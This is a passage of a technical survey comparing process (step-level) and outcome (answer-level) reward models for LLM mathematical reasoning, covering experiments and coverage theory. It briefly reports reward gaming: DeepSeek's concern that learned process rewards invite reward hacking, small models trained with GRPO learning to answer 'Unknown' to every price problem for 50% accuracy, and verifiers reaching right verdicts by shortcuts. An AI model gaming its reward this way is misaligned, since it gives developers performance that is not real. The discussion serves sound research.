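The implicit method that Yuan and colleagues developed also measures advantage, but it needs neither a prover nor step labels. It uses two language models, one in training and a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the first model's starting point. The reward for a step s is

r(s) = β log [ π(s | prefix) / π_ref(s | prefix) ],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to the step, and β is a constant. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05. A step that the trained model considers 20 times as likely as the reference model does then earns 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15, and a step it considers a twentieth as likely earns −0.15.

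The step rewards add up to the solution's reward. Training converts this total into a probability and compares it with the outcome label using cross-entropy loss. This makes solutions with right answers more likely under the trained model and those with wrong answers less likely. A step that often appears in successful solutions and rarely in failed ones gets a positive reward.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of step rewards up to a step is a kind of average of the total rewards for the possible endings. It lies between a plain average, which soft rollout labels estimate, and a maximum, which hard labels estimate, so it behaves like a value. But the result holds for any pair of language models, even an untrained pair. It guarantees that the step rewards agree with the model's scores for complete solutions, but not that those scores are right. If the outcome labels do not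 cover a kind of solution, the step rewards for it are no better supported than those scores.

In their tests, the implicit PRM chose better solutions to MATH problems than their own version of Math-Shepherd did. Collecting labels for that version took 38.8 times as much computing as training an ORM. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit PRM brought no improvement. The training problems had to be relevant to the test problems, but more varied solutions to the training problems made little difference.

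Other researchers had less success with the method. Zhang and colleagues tested two public PRMs that use it in a best-of-8 test. Under the most favourable scoring rule, the PRMs averaged 62.5% and 63.0%, while a majority vote reached 66.2%. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports 42.1% to 49.5% for implicit rewards in three small beam searches on MATH problems, compared with 50.9% to 52.1% for a standard PRM.

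### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs one score per solution. The three common rules multiply the step scores, take the lowest one, or take the last one. Each rule prefers a different solution in this invented example:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.70, 0.95 | **0.63** | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| B | Ten steps of 0.90 | 0.35 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
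| C | 0.60, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.99** |

Multiplying the step scores penalizes longer solutions. Five steps with scores of 0.95 give 0.77, and twenty such steps give 0.36. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this is reasonable, because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. But if the PRM underestimates and gives 0.95 to steps that are certainly correct, the product penalizes long solutions unfairly. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind. Taking the minimum score penalizes length less, though a longer solution still has more chances to contain one low score. The last score doesn't depend directly on length.

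A single scoring error also affects each rule differently. Suppose the PRM gives 0.10 to a correct but unfamiliar step in the middle of solution B. The product falls from 0.35 to 0.04 and the minimum from 0.90 to 0.10, while the last score doesn't change. If the PRM instead gives a high score to the only wrong step in a solution, neither the product nor the minimum reveals the error. The last score can still reveal it if the PRM takes the whole prefix into account, but this rule fails completely if the PRM misjudges the last step.

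The right rule depends on what the scores measure. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is why Lightman and colleagues chose it. Values already include the risk of later mistakes, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times. If three steps each leave a 75% chance of success, the product of their values is 0.42, but the chance of success is still 75%. For values, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last score, though they note that this abandons the original purpose of a PRM. It amounts to using the PRM as an ORM. Adding up advantages gives the same ranking as the last value, because the intermediate values cancel and all solutions to a problem start from the same value.

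In practice, the choice of rule matters less than this reasoning suggests. Lightman and colleagues tested both the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as positive or negative in each case. Accuracy on 500 problems ranged from 77.4% to 78.2% across the four combinations, a difference of four problems. Zhang and colleagues compared all three rules in best-of-8 tests on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for five of their PRMs.

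| PRM | Labels | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |

Using the last score works best for the first PRM, as the argument implies, but not for the other two PRMs with rollout labels. When a larger policy generated the solutions, the first PRM's three averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

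The differences may be small partly because the last score is often the lowest. For four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so their scores for whole solutions partly reflected the answer, even under a rule meant to find the weakest step.

### Scores that depend on earlier steps

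Several newer designs build the connection between steps into the PRM itself. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) trains the PRM to rank a solution's steps correctly by value, and reports an 11.6% gain in accuracy over earlier methods when choosing among solutions generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Linking Process to Outcome* models the probability that each step is the first wrong one, and connects these estimates to the final answer using the rules of probability. Gan and colleagues object that both methods treat a solution as invalid from its first error onwards, even if a later step corrects it.

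Their alternative, reasoning state propagation, estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier one. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the new probability is

p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair.

In the algebra problem, suppose that p is 0.95 after line 2 and that the policy later notices its mistake. With invented break and repair probabilities, the calculation runs as follows:

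| Line | Break | Repair | Probability that the reasoning is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: So 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4: So x = 7 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 5: Wait, 2 times 7 is 14, so 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Scoring by the product or the minimum would reject this solution because of line 3. Gan and colleagues use the last probability as the solution's score, so a successful correction restores it. They can also train on step labels and outcome labels together, applying step labels to the intermediate probabilities and outcome labels to the last one. Because the last probability depends on every earlier step, an outcome label adjusts the estimates for all of them.

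They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of outcome labels. In their widest beam search, it solved 79.8% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.8% for Zhang and colleagues' PRM. In best-of-N, the two scored almost the same, at 74.4% and 74.1%. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered the score by 3.3 points in beam search and 1.3 on *ProcessBench*.

In the reinforcement learning test described above, the new PRM raised the policy's average to 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for answer checking alone. All of that gain came from one benchmark, the AIME mathematics contest, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five, the policy averaged 70.7% with the new PRM and 70.9% with answer checking alone.

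The step labels also provide little direct evidence for the repair estimates, because PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first error. The PRM has to learn about repairs mainly from outcome labels, which show that a solution recovered but not where. Public datasets contained so few examples of recovery that Gan and colleagues had another language model label about 10,000 pairs of steps to check the estimates. Repair scores were generally higher for pairs that this model labelled as recoveries, but the check depends on those labels being accurate.

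## Does supervising the steps work better than supervising the answer?

Supervising the steps has a clearer advantage when training reward models than when training policies, where simply checking the final answer is hard to beat. In some experiments, researchers train one reward model on step labels and another on outcome labels, then test how well each judges solutions from a fixed policy. In others, they train policies with the two kinds of feedback and compare the results.

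### Grade-school problems, 2022

The two best-known comparisons date from 2022 and 2023. They used much weaker models than those of 2026, so their exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained policies from a 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on GSM8K. They trained the process-based policy to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. They gave the outcome-based policy only five worked examples, then repeatedly had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem and trained it on the ones with the right answer. "Process-based" here covers more than scoring steps with a PRM, because imitating a worked solution also gives the policy a target for every step.

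The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. The researchers estimated trace error by having people read 200 correct-answer solutions from each model.

| Policy | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
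| Outcome-based | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process-based | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process-based | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two policies gave almost equally accurate answers, but the outcome-based one more often reached them by bad reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The outcome-based policy correctly answered 12, but its explanation included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

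The trace errors are rough estimates because the raters often disagreed. With majority voting, the outcome-based policy's trace error is 7.9% if both raters must find an error and 31.7% if one is enough. For the process-based policy, the figures are 4.8% and 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

Accounts of this study differ on which method needed fewer labels. Uesato and colleagues report that outcome supervision did, using one to four tokens of labelling per question, while the worked solutions used hundreds. Lightman and colleagues describe the same study as showing that process supervision got similar results with less data. They may have been referring to the reward models, since the PRM learned from only 1,560 human-labelled solutions and the ORM learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems. But a program could label the ORM's solutions, and the PRM started from the trained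 ORM, so it had already benefited from the larger dataset.

The ORM also judged steps fairly well. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer. When they trained the outcome-based policy on the ORM's scores rather than on answer checks, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

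They also trained the imitation-learned policy further with reinforcement learning, using the ORM for the reward in one run and the PRM in another. The ORM run had a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the PRM run. The human step labels therefore brought no measurable benefit as a training reward, though there were few of them.

Neither kind of supervision helped much outside the training data. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, every model got between 60% and 70% of the questions wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision.

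### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues compared only reward models. At each model scale, one fixed policy generated all the solutions, and they didn't train it against the reward models' scores. Their large process reward model (PRM) selected from 1,860 solutions to each problem, and its selections were correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The large outcome reward model (ORM) did slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM clearly beat both. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions per problem increased.

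On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM averaged 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM was worse than a majority vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, and its overall lead over voting came from the AMC mathematics contests. Even on the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM's accuracy, unlike the PRM's, fell slightly as the number of solutions rose, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored too highly.

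These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The PRM used PRM800K, for which Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that were convincing but wrong. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large, with 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. PRM800K had too few right answers to train an ORM well, and adding random solutions to it didn't help. The ORM's labels were also flawed, because checking only the final answer marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The PRM could have performed better because of its better-chosen solutions or its cleaner labels.

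To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with models pretrained on about 200 times less computation. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM acted as the labeller. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained reward models on the same solutions with three sets of labels:

- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected.
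- Outcome labels from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if it accepted every step.
- Outcome labels from checking the final answer.

In a best-of-500 test, the reward model trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. The model trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, and the one trained on answer checks came third. The first two used the same labeller and the same solutions, so the gap between them comes from the step labels showing where the mistake is. The gap between the two outcome-trained models comes largely from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the large PRM can reject and an answer check cannot.

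This comparison is the cleanest early evidence for step labels, but it measures their value per solution rather than per hour of work. Lightman and colleagues argue that when no program can check the answer, step labels and outcome labels take people about the same amount of work, because either way a person has to look for the first mistake. On MATH, a program can check the answer, so outcome labels take almost no human work. The comparison is also limited because the small models were learning to copy a larger model, whose errors became part of their training data.

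The results are compatible with the earlier study on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues had compared. Process supervision pulled ahead when the amounts were equal. (Theorists have since proved that the two are statistically equivalent, up to a factor that depends on solution length, if coverage is good enough.)

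### DeepSeek-R1 and the turn to answer checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how well a model can learn to reason without step rewards. The report describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning from a base model that had not been given worked solutions to teach it reasoning. Its rewards came from rules, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code, and another rule checked the format. The second model, R1, went through a longer training process and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

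DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the decisions in the report, lists DeepSeek's reasons. Single steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model complicates the whole system.

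The first two reasons apply specifically to supervising steps, and both are partly about coverage. A PRM trained on neatly divided mathematical solutions has learned from few examples of reasoning that wanders, backtracks or has no natural divisions. The objection about reward hacking also applies to learned outcome models, and DeepSeek avoided those too when it trained R1-Zero. R1-Zero's success therefore shows that a rule can be a better reward than a learned model, without showing that answers are a better target than steps. In a field where no rule can check the answer, a developer would need a learned model to supervise either steps or answers.

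R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, which answer checks could not fix. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered the model's performance. Uesato and colleagues had anticipated this kind of trade-off in 2022, arguing that process-based feedback favours steps that people understand, while outcome-based feedback favours whatever gets the result.

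DeepSeek's decision was an engineering judgement, not a controlled comparison. Controlled comparisons from 2026 of trained policies give mixed results. In the tests described earlier, Gan and colleagues found that adding a PRM to answer checks could raise or lower a policy's accuracy, depending on the PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM, also described earlier, was a better reward than answer checks for a small mathematics model.

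### A task where every process reward failed

The most negative result for step rewards comes from Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model reads statements about the prices of dishes and works out one price by following a chain of 5 to 14 equations. In the second, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. About half of the problems have no valid derivation, and the model should recognize this.

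The researchers split the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They took rewards from a language model acting as judge, from a rule that matched intermediate values, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried different ways of combining step rewards with the answer reward. None of these methods gave a useful learning signal on either task at any model size. They mention this result only in an appendix and give no figures.

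Poor training-data coverage cannot explain why the matching rule failed. Every intermediate value in the price problems has a known correct answer, so the rule needed no learned judge. The models solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price problems before training, so they may have written too few good steps for any reward to reinforce.

Answer rewards did no better on this task. With GRPO, which DeepSeek also used for R1-Zero, all three models learned to reply "Unknown" to every price problem, which gave them 50% accuracy without any reasoning. On the logic problems, where guessing gives about 50%, they scored 50.3%, 61.0% and 78.3%.

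Training worked when each group of attempts included a correct worked solution, which gave the algorithm a good example to compare with the rest. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved the most, and then solved 99.3% of the price problems. Under the definition used by Uesato and colleagues, learning from worked solutions is itself a form of process supervision. The study by Liu and colleagues is therefore evidence against step rewards on very hard tasks, but not against giving a model information about the steps.

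### Learning to check steps from answers alone

A result from September 2026 weakens the distinction between the two kinds of supervision. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models without any step labels and found that they became good at checking steps. The method, called TIPS, works like this:

1. The reward model reads a problem and a finished solution.
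2. It writes out its own reasoning about the solution.
3. It labels each step as right or wrong, then gives a verdict on the whole solution.
4. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step labels don't affect the reward.

Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful response more likely, including the reasoning and the step labels. If careful checking leads to better verdicts, training should reinforce it.

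Fan and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average F1 on *ProcessBench* from 60.3 to 85.2 using 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered step labels, scored 78.3. The implicit method described earlier also learns from outcomes alone, but scored only 41.5 using a closely related Qwen model and 197,000 solutions.

The gain from training seems to come from the written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the related model give its labels without reasoning first, training improved its F1 by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned. They also tested a PRM trained on rollout labels from the same starting model, which scored 61.7 against 77.7 for TIPS. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the rollout-trained PRM writes no reasoning.

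Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much information the written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what is already in R, the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts writing. On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the true verdict D is at that point. H_b(Pₑ) is a penalty that grows as the error rate of the model's verdicts rises from 0 to 50%. H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain D would still be if the model also knew every step label.

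Suppose two verdicts are equally likely before the model reasons, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If 10% of the model's verdicts are wrong, the penalty is 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

The guarantee is weak. A yes-or-no verdict holds at most 1 bit, so the right side of the inequality cannot exceed 1. Finding the first error in an eight-step solution takes up to 3.2 bits, because there are nine possible results: one for each step and one for no error. The inequality also concerns the written reasoning and does not guarantee that the model's final step labels are right. The starting model probably already had much of the ability to check steps, and training on verdicts made it use that ability more reliably.

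Fan and colleagues expect the effect to weaken in four situations, and their experiments illustrate some of them:

- **The model can guess the verdict without checking.** If it can predict from superficial features that a solution is wrong, H(D | R) is small and training gives it little reason to examine the steps.
- **Training fails to improve the verdicts.** The penalty for errors then stays large.
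- **The steps don't settle the outcome.** An AI agent that searches the web may fail because it never took a necessary action, even though no action it took was clearly wrong. On a benchmark of such tasks, TIPS raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to only 49.1%.
- **The starting model reasons poorly.** An older Qwen model quickly got better at verdicts, but its step-checking peaked early and then got worse. A version of the same model that had learned from R1's reasoning improved at both.

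The last case matters most for coverage. Training on verdicts can reinforce a skill the model already has, but it can also teach a weaker model to get the verdict right by a shortcut. A developer who checks only verdict accuracy would not see the difference.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Answer checks rely on right answers usually coming from sound reasoning. In the *ProcessBench* figures given earlier, this held for GSM8K, where only 3.5% of right-answer solutions contained a wrong step, but not for Omni-MATH, where 51.8% did. Zheng and colleagues found that no model had a notably higher rate of these flawed solutions than the others, and that every model's rate was higher on harder problems.

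If these policies had received rewards for right answers on Omni-MATH, more than half of the rewarded solutions would have contained a mistake. Zheng and colleagues see this as a limitation of rewarding answers alone. This error rate also suggests that the ORM in the 2022 study evaluated steps well partly because GSM8K is easy. When wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, outcome labels and step labels are almost the same.

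But these percentages come from 2024 models, and newer models may have different rates. They also don't show whether training on answers makes reasoning worse. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues gave their imitation-trained policy extra training on answers. Its final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

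A PRM should be able to catch these solutions, but most did so poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions that combine a right answer with a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, their own 72-billion-parameter PRM identified the error in 58.1% of cases, and their smaller PRM in 53.9%. Every other public PRM they tested scored below 50%. A PRM trained on human labels scored 38.2%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored only 3.8%. Rollout labels are especially unsuited to this task because a step is labeled good if it can still lead to the right answer.

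### What best-of-N hides

Because best-of-N tests check only final answers, they can make a poor step-checker look as good as an excellent one, or better. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to an olympiad problem. Three reach the right answer, but each of those three contains a wrong step. A reward model that recognizes plausible answers but cannot check reasoning picks one of the three and gets full credit. A perfect step-checker finds a fault in all eight, so it may well choose one of the five with wrong answers. If one of the three were sound, both reward models would succeed and receive the same score.

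Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained PRMs on different labels. The ranking in their best-of-8 test was the reverse of the ranking on *ProcessBench*:

| Labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The best-of-8 scores are within a point of each other, so their order may be due to chance. The larger problem is that a 16-point difference in the ability to find errors barely affected the scores.

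Best-of-8 accuracy also differed little between outcome and process supervision. In Zhang and colleagues' main best-of-8 test, their 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model (ORM) averaged 68.9% and their process reward model (PRM) of the same size averaged 69.3%. On *ProcessBench*, where they had the ORM score each step separately, the ORM's F1 was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3. A developer who only wants to pick right answers could use either, but the ORM would be a poor choice for finding mistakes. In TIPS, training also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 by 25 points but its best-of-8 accuracy by only half a point, from 72.8% to 73.3%.

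This bias affects the 2023 comparison because Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models only by best-of-N. It works against a PRM that correctly rejects flawed solutions, so it does not explain why their PRM scored higher. But the size of the PRM's lead is weak evidence of how accurately it judged individual steps.

Tests of trained policies also miss faulty reasoning when they score only final answers. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by paying people to read the solutions. Their outcome-based and process-based policies would have looked almost identical on final answers alone.

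## What does theory say about coverage?

Experiments can show that step labels helped a particular model, but not whether a better method could have learned as much from the answers alone. Theorists study how many labelled solutions the best possible method would need to predict how well a different policy will do. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that answers are nearly as good as step labels for this purpose if the data cover the new policy well enough. Their proof uses an exact definition of coverage, which text generated by a language model often fails to meet.

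### Two ways to measure coverage

The theory describes reasoning as a series of states and actions. A state is the situation in which the policy takes its next step, an action is the step it takes, and a trajectory is the whole sequence from problem to answer. One policy wrote the training solutions, and someone wants to evaluate or train a new one. A concentrability coefficient compares how often the two policies do the same thing. Jia and colleagues use two versions:

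- The trajectory coefficient, C_traj, looks at every possible trajectory. It is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of producing a trajectory and the old policy's probability of producing it.
- The state-action coefficient, C_sa, looks at every state and action. It is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of reaching that state and taking that action, and the old policy's probability of doing so.

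Suppose every solution has ten steps and each step is a choice between two options, A and B. The old policy chooses at random, so each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible solutions has a probability of 1/1,024. The new policy always chooses A, so it writes the same solution with probability 1. C_traj is therefore 1 ÷ (1/1,024) = 1,024, and about one training solution in 1,024 matches what the new policy writes.

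C_sa depends on what counts as a state. Suppose that earlier choices don't affect the current situation, so all paths merge into one shared state before each step, and both policies always reach it. The new policy chooses A there with probability 1 and the old policy with probability 1/2, so C_sa is 2. Half of the training solutions contain the new policy's choice at any given step, although hardly any contain it at all ten steps.

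If the state records more about the past, C_sa rises:

| What the state records, besides the step number | C_sa |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| The previous choice | 4 |
| The last four choices | 32 |
| How many times the policy has chosen A | 1,024 |
| Every earlier choice | 1,024 |

The fourth row shows that merging paths is not always enough, because the old policy also has to reach the new policy's states often. Many paths lead to a count of five, but only one leads to nine As in nine steps, and the new policy always takes that one.

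C_sa cannot exceed C_traj, because the probability of reaching a state and taking an action is a sum over all the trajectories that do so, and a ratio of two sums is never larger than the largest ratio between their matching terms. The gap between the coefficients can grow exponentially with trajectory length. With 20 steps, C_traj in this example is over a million, while C_sa is still 2 if all paths merge.

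### What the theorem guarantees

Step labels give the reward for each state and action directly, so learning from them usually requires only a low C_sa. Jia and colleagues' main theorem shows that a low C_sa is also enough for learning from outcome labels. Researchers had expected this to require a low C_traj, because an outcome label applies to a whole trajectory.

In their setting, a researcher has n solutions and the total reward for each, which is the sum of H step rewards and lies between 0 and 1. The researcher also has a set R of candidate reward models, each of which assigns a reward to every possible step. The method picks the candidate whose summed step rewards have the smallest squared error against the observed totals. This candidate, r̂, is a kind of PRM trained without step labels.

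Let J(π) be the true average reward of a new policy π, and let J_r̂(π) be the average that r̂ predicts for it. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C_sa × log(|R|/δ) / n ).

H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of training solutions. C_sa compares π with the policy that wrote those solutions.

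Suppose the constant in the bound is 1, there are a million candidates, δ is 5%, and the error must not exceed 0.1. With ten steps, the bound requires about 3.4 million solutions if C_sa is 2 and about 1.7 billion if C_sa is 1,024. Real data may require far fewer, because the theorem covers the worst case. Doubling the number of steps to 20 multiplies the requirement by 8 if C_sa stays at 2, but by about 8,000 if C_sa doubles with each added step.

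Jia and colleagues also use the theorem for training. They fit r̂ on half of the solutions, use it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and pass the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. The data must then cover every policy the algorithm might produce. A more cautious version evaluates each policy under the least favourable model that still fits the data, and needs the data to cover only the best policy.

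Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in H, the number of steps. A polynomial factor is a fixed power of H, such as H³, and grows much more slowly than an exponential one such as 2ᴴ. If experiments find a larger gap, they suspect the algorithms are the cause.

Ren and Xie (2026) worked out the remaining disadvantage of outcome labels more exactly in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, a preprint that shares an author with the earlier paper. They give an algorithm whose error is at most of order H²√(C_sa/n) and prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. (Their total reward can be as large as H, so the H² is not directly comparable with H^(3/2) above.) Outcome labels add a factor of H compared with step rewards. The proof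 uses a case with two actions, no randomness in what follows an action, and a C_sa of at most 2, where the extra factor comes entirely from replacing H separate rewards with a single number.

These theorems apply to a fixed dataset. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied methods that collect their own data as they learn. They found that outcome rewards are again enough to reach an error of ε, using on the order of C_cov × H³/ε² trajectories. C_cov is the lowest state-action coefficient that any choice of data could achieve for all the policies considered.

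### Why the step errors cannot hide

A reward model can fit total rewards and still be wrong about individual steps. If it overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates another by 0.3, the errors cancel in the total. A new policy might combine overrated steps without the underrated ones that offset them. Shared states limit this problem because, under the Markov property, what follows a state depends only on that state, not on the path to it.

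Suppose that the training solutions reach a certain state by two routes and leave it by two continuations. The reward model is wrong about all four, and its total errors are as follows:

| | Continuation underrated by 0.3 | Continuation overrated by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Route overrated by 0.3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Route underrated by 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |

Because of the Markov property, the data contain all four combinations of route and continuation. Two of them have large total errors, so this reward model fits the data badly and the method picks another. The errors cancel in all four combinations only if every route has the same error and every continuation has the opposite one. In that case, they also cancel for a new policy that takes these routes and continuations in different proportions.

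Jia and colleagues extend this argument to every state. If the old policy often reaches a state, the errors before it must be nearly constant, and so must the errors after it. States where the errors vary widely must be rare in the data, and the new policy reaches them at most C_sa times as often as the old policy does. The proof therefore uses the ratio at each state and doesn't multiply ratios along a whole trajectory.

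The same argument shows that the theorem guarantees accurate totals but not accurate judgements of individual steps. A reward model that overrates every route into a state by 0.3 and underrates every continuation from it by 0.3 still predicts all the totals perfectly. A reward model could therefore satisfy the theorem and still do badly on *ProcessBench*.

### When the state is the whole prefix

A language model generates each word based on all the text before it. If the state is all of that text, two solutions that differ in one early word never return to a shared state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. When each action adds a token to the text, the last state contains the whole trajectory, so C_sa essentially reduces to C_traj. In the ten-step example, both equal 1,024.

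When coverage is poor, the theorem still implies that learning from outcomes is not much worse than learning from step labels, because learning from step labels also depends on C_sa. Jia and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, any method needs at least C_sa/ε² samples to find a policy within ε of the best one. Poor coverage therefore hurts both kinds of supervision, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that either will work.

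Coverage depends on how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Suppose the new policy always takes a step to which the old policy gave a probability of 90%, rather than 50%. The coefficient is then (1/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 for ten steps, but about 38,000 for 100 steps. A small change at each step can leave short solutions well covered and long ones almost uncovered. Dividing the same text into fewer, longer steps does not help, because the probability of the whole text stays the same.

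These coefficients may make coverage look worse than it is for real reward models. "Call the numerator x" and "Let x be the numerator" are different prefixes, but they leave the solution at the same mathematical point. If the wording made no difference to the reward or to either policy's next step, they would count as one state. A language model's next step depends somewhat on wording, so real prefixes can be merged only approximately. Ren and Xie also mention a looser measure, which compares the two policies only through the functions that the method might learn. A difference between the policies then matters only if some candidate function responds to it. This is closer to the practical question of whether a PRM's scoring generalizes to new cases.

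### When one wrong step spoils the solution

Theorem 1 also requires the outcome to be the sum of the step rewards. If each step of a proof has a reward of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the validity of the proof is the product of these rewards rather than their sum, because one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid.

Ren and Xie show that when the outcome is a product, any method that learns from a fixed set of outcomes may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even if C_sa is small and transitions are deterministic.

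The ten-step example shows how this can happen. Suppose that exactly one of the two options is right at each step and that the old policy still chooses at random. Only one solution in 1,024 succeeds. If each solution gets a single label, nearly every label is "wrong" and rules out just one of the 1,024 possible combinations. With a label on every step, one solution would be enough to find the right combination, because a wrong choice at a step shows that the other option is right. Labels that stop at the first error are much less informative here, because they reach the tenth step only if the first nine are right, which happens once in 512 solutions.

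The product becomes a sum again if the state records whether every step so far has been right and the reward comes only at the end. But the old policy reaches the tenth step without a mistake once in 512 solutions, and then chooses correctly half the time, so C_sa is again 1,024. The rewritten problem therefore meets one of the theorem's conditions but not the other.

The coefficient is much lower when the old policy is competent. If the policy chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step, 35% of its ten-step solutions succeed and the coefficient is 2.9. Outcome labels therefore contain the least information where success is rare. Rollout labels have the same weakness on problems that are too hard for the model that completes the rollouts.

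Some outcomes other than sums are easier to handle. Ren and Xie give conditions under which the number of trajectories needed stays polynomial. These conditions require differences between step rewards to remain visible both in the combined outcome and in the targets that the algorithm calculates at each step.

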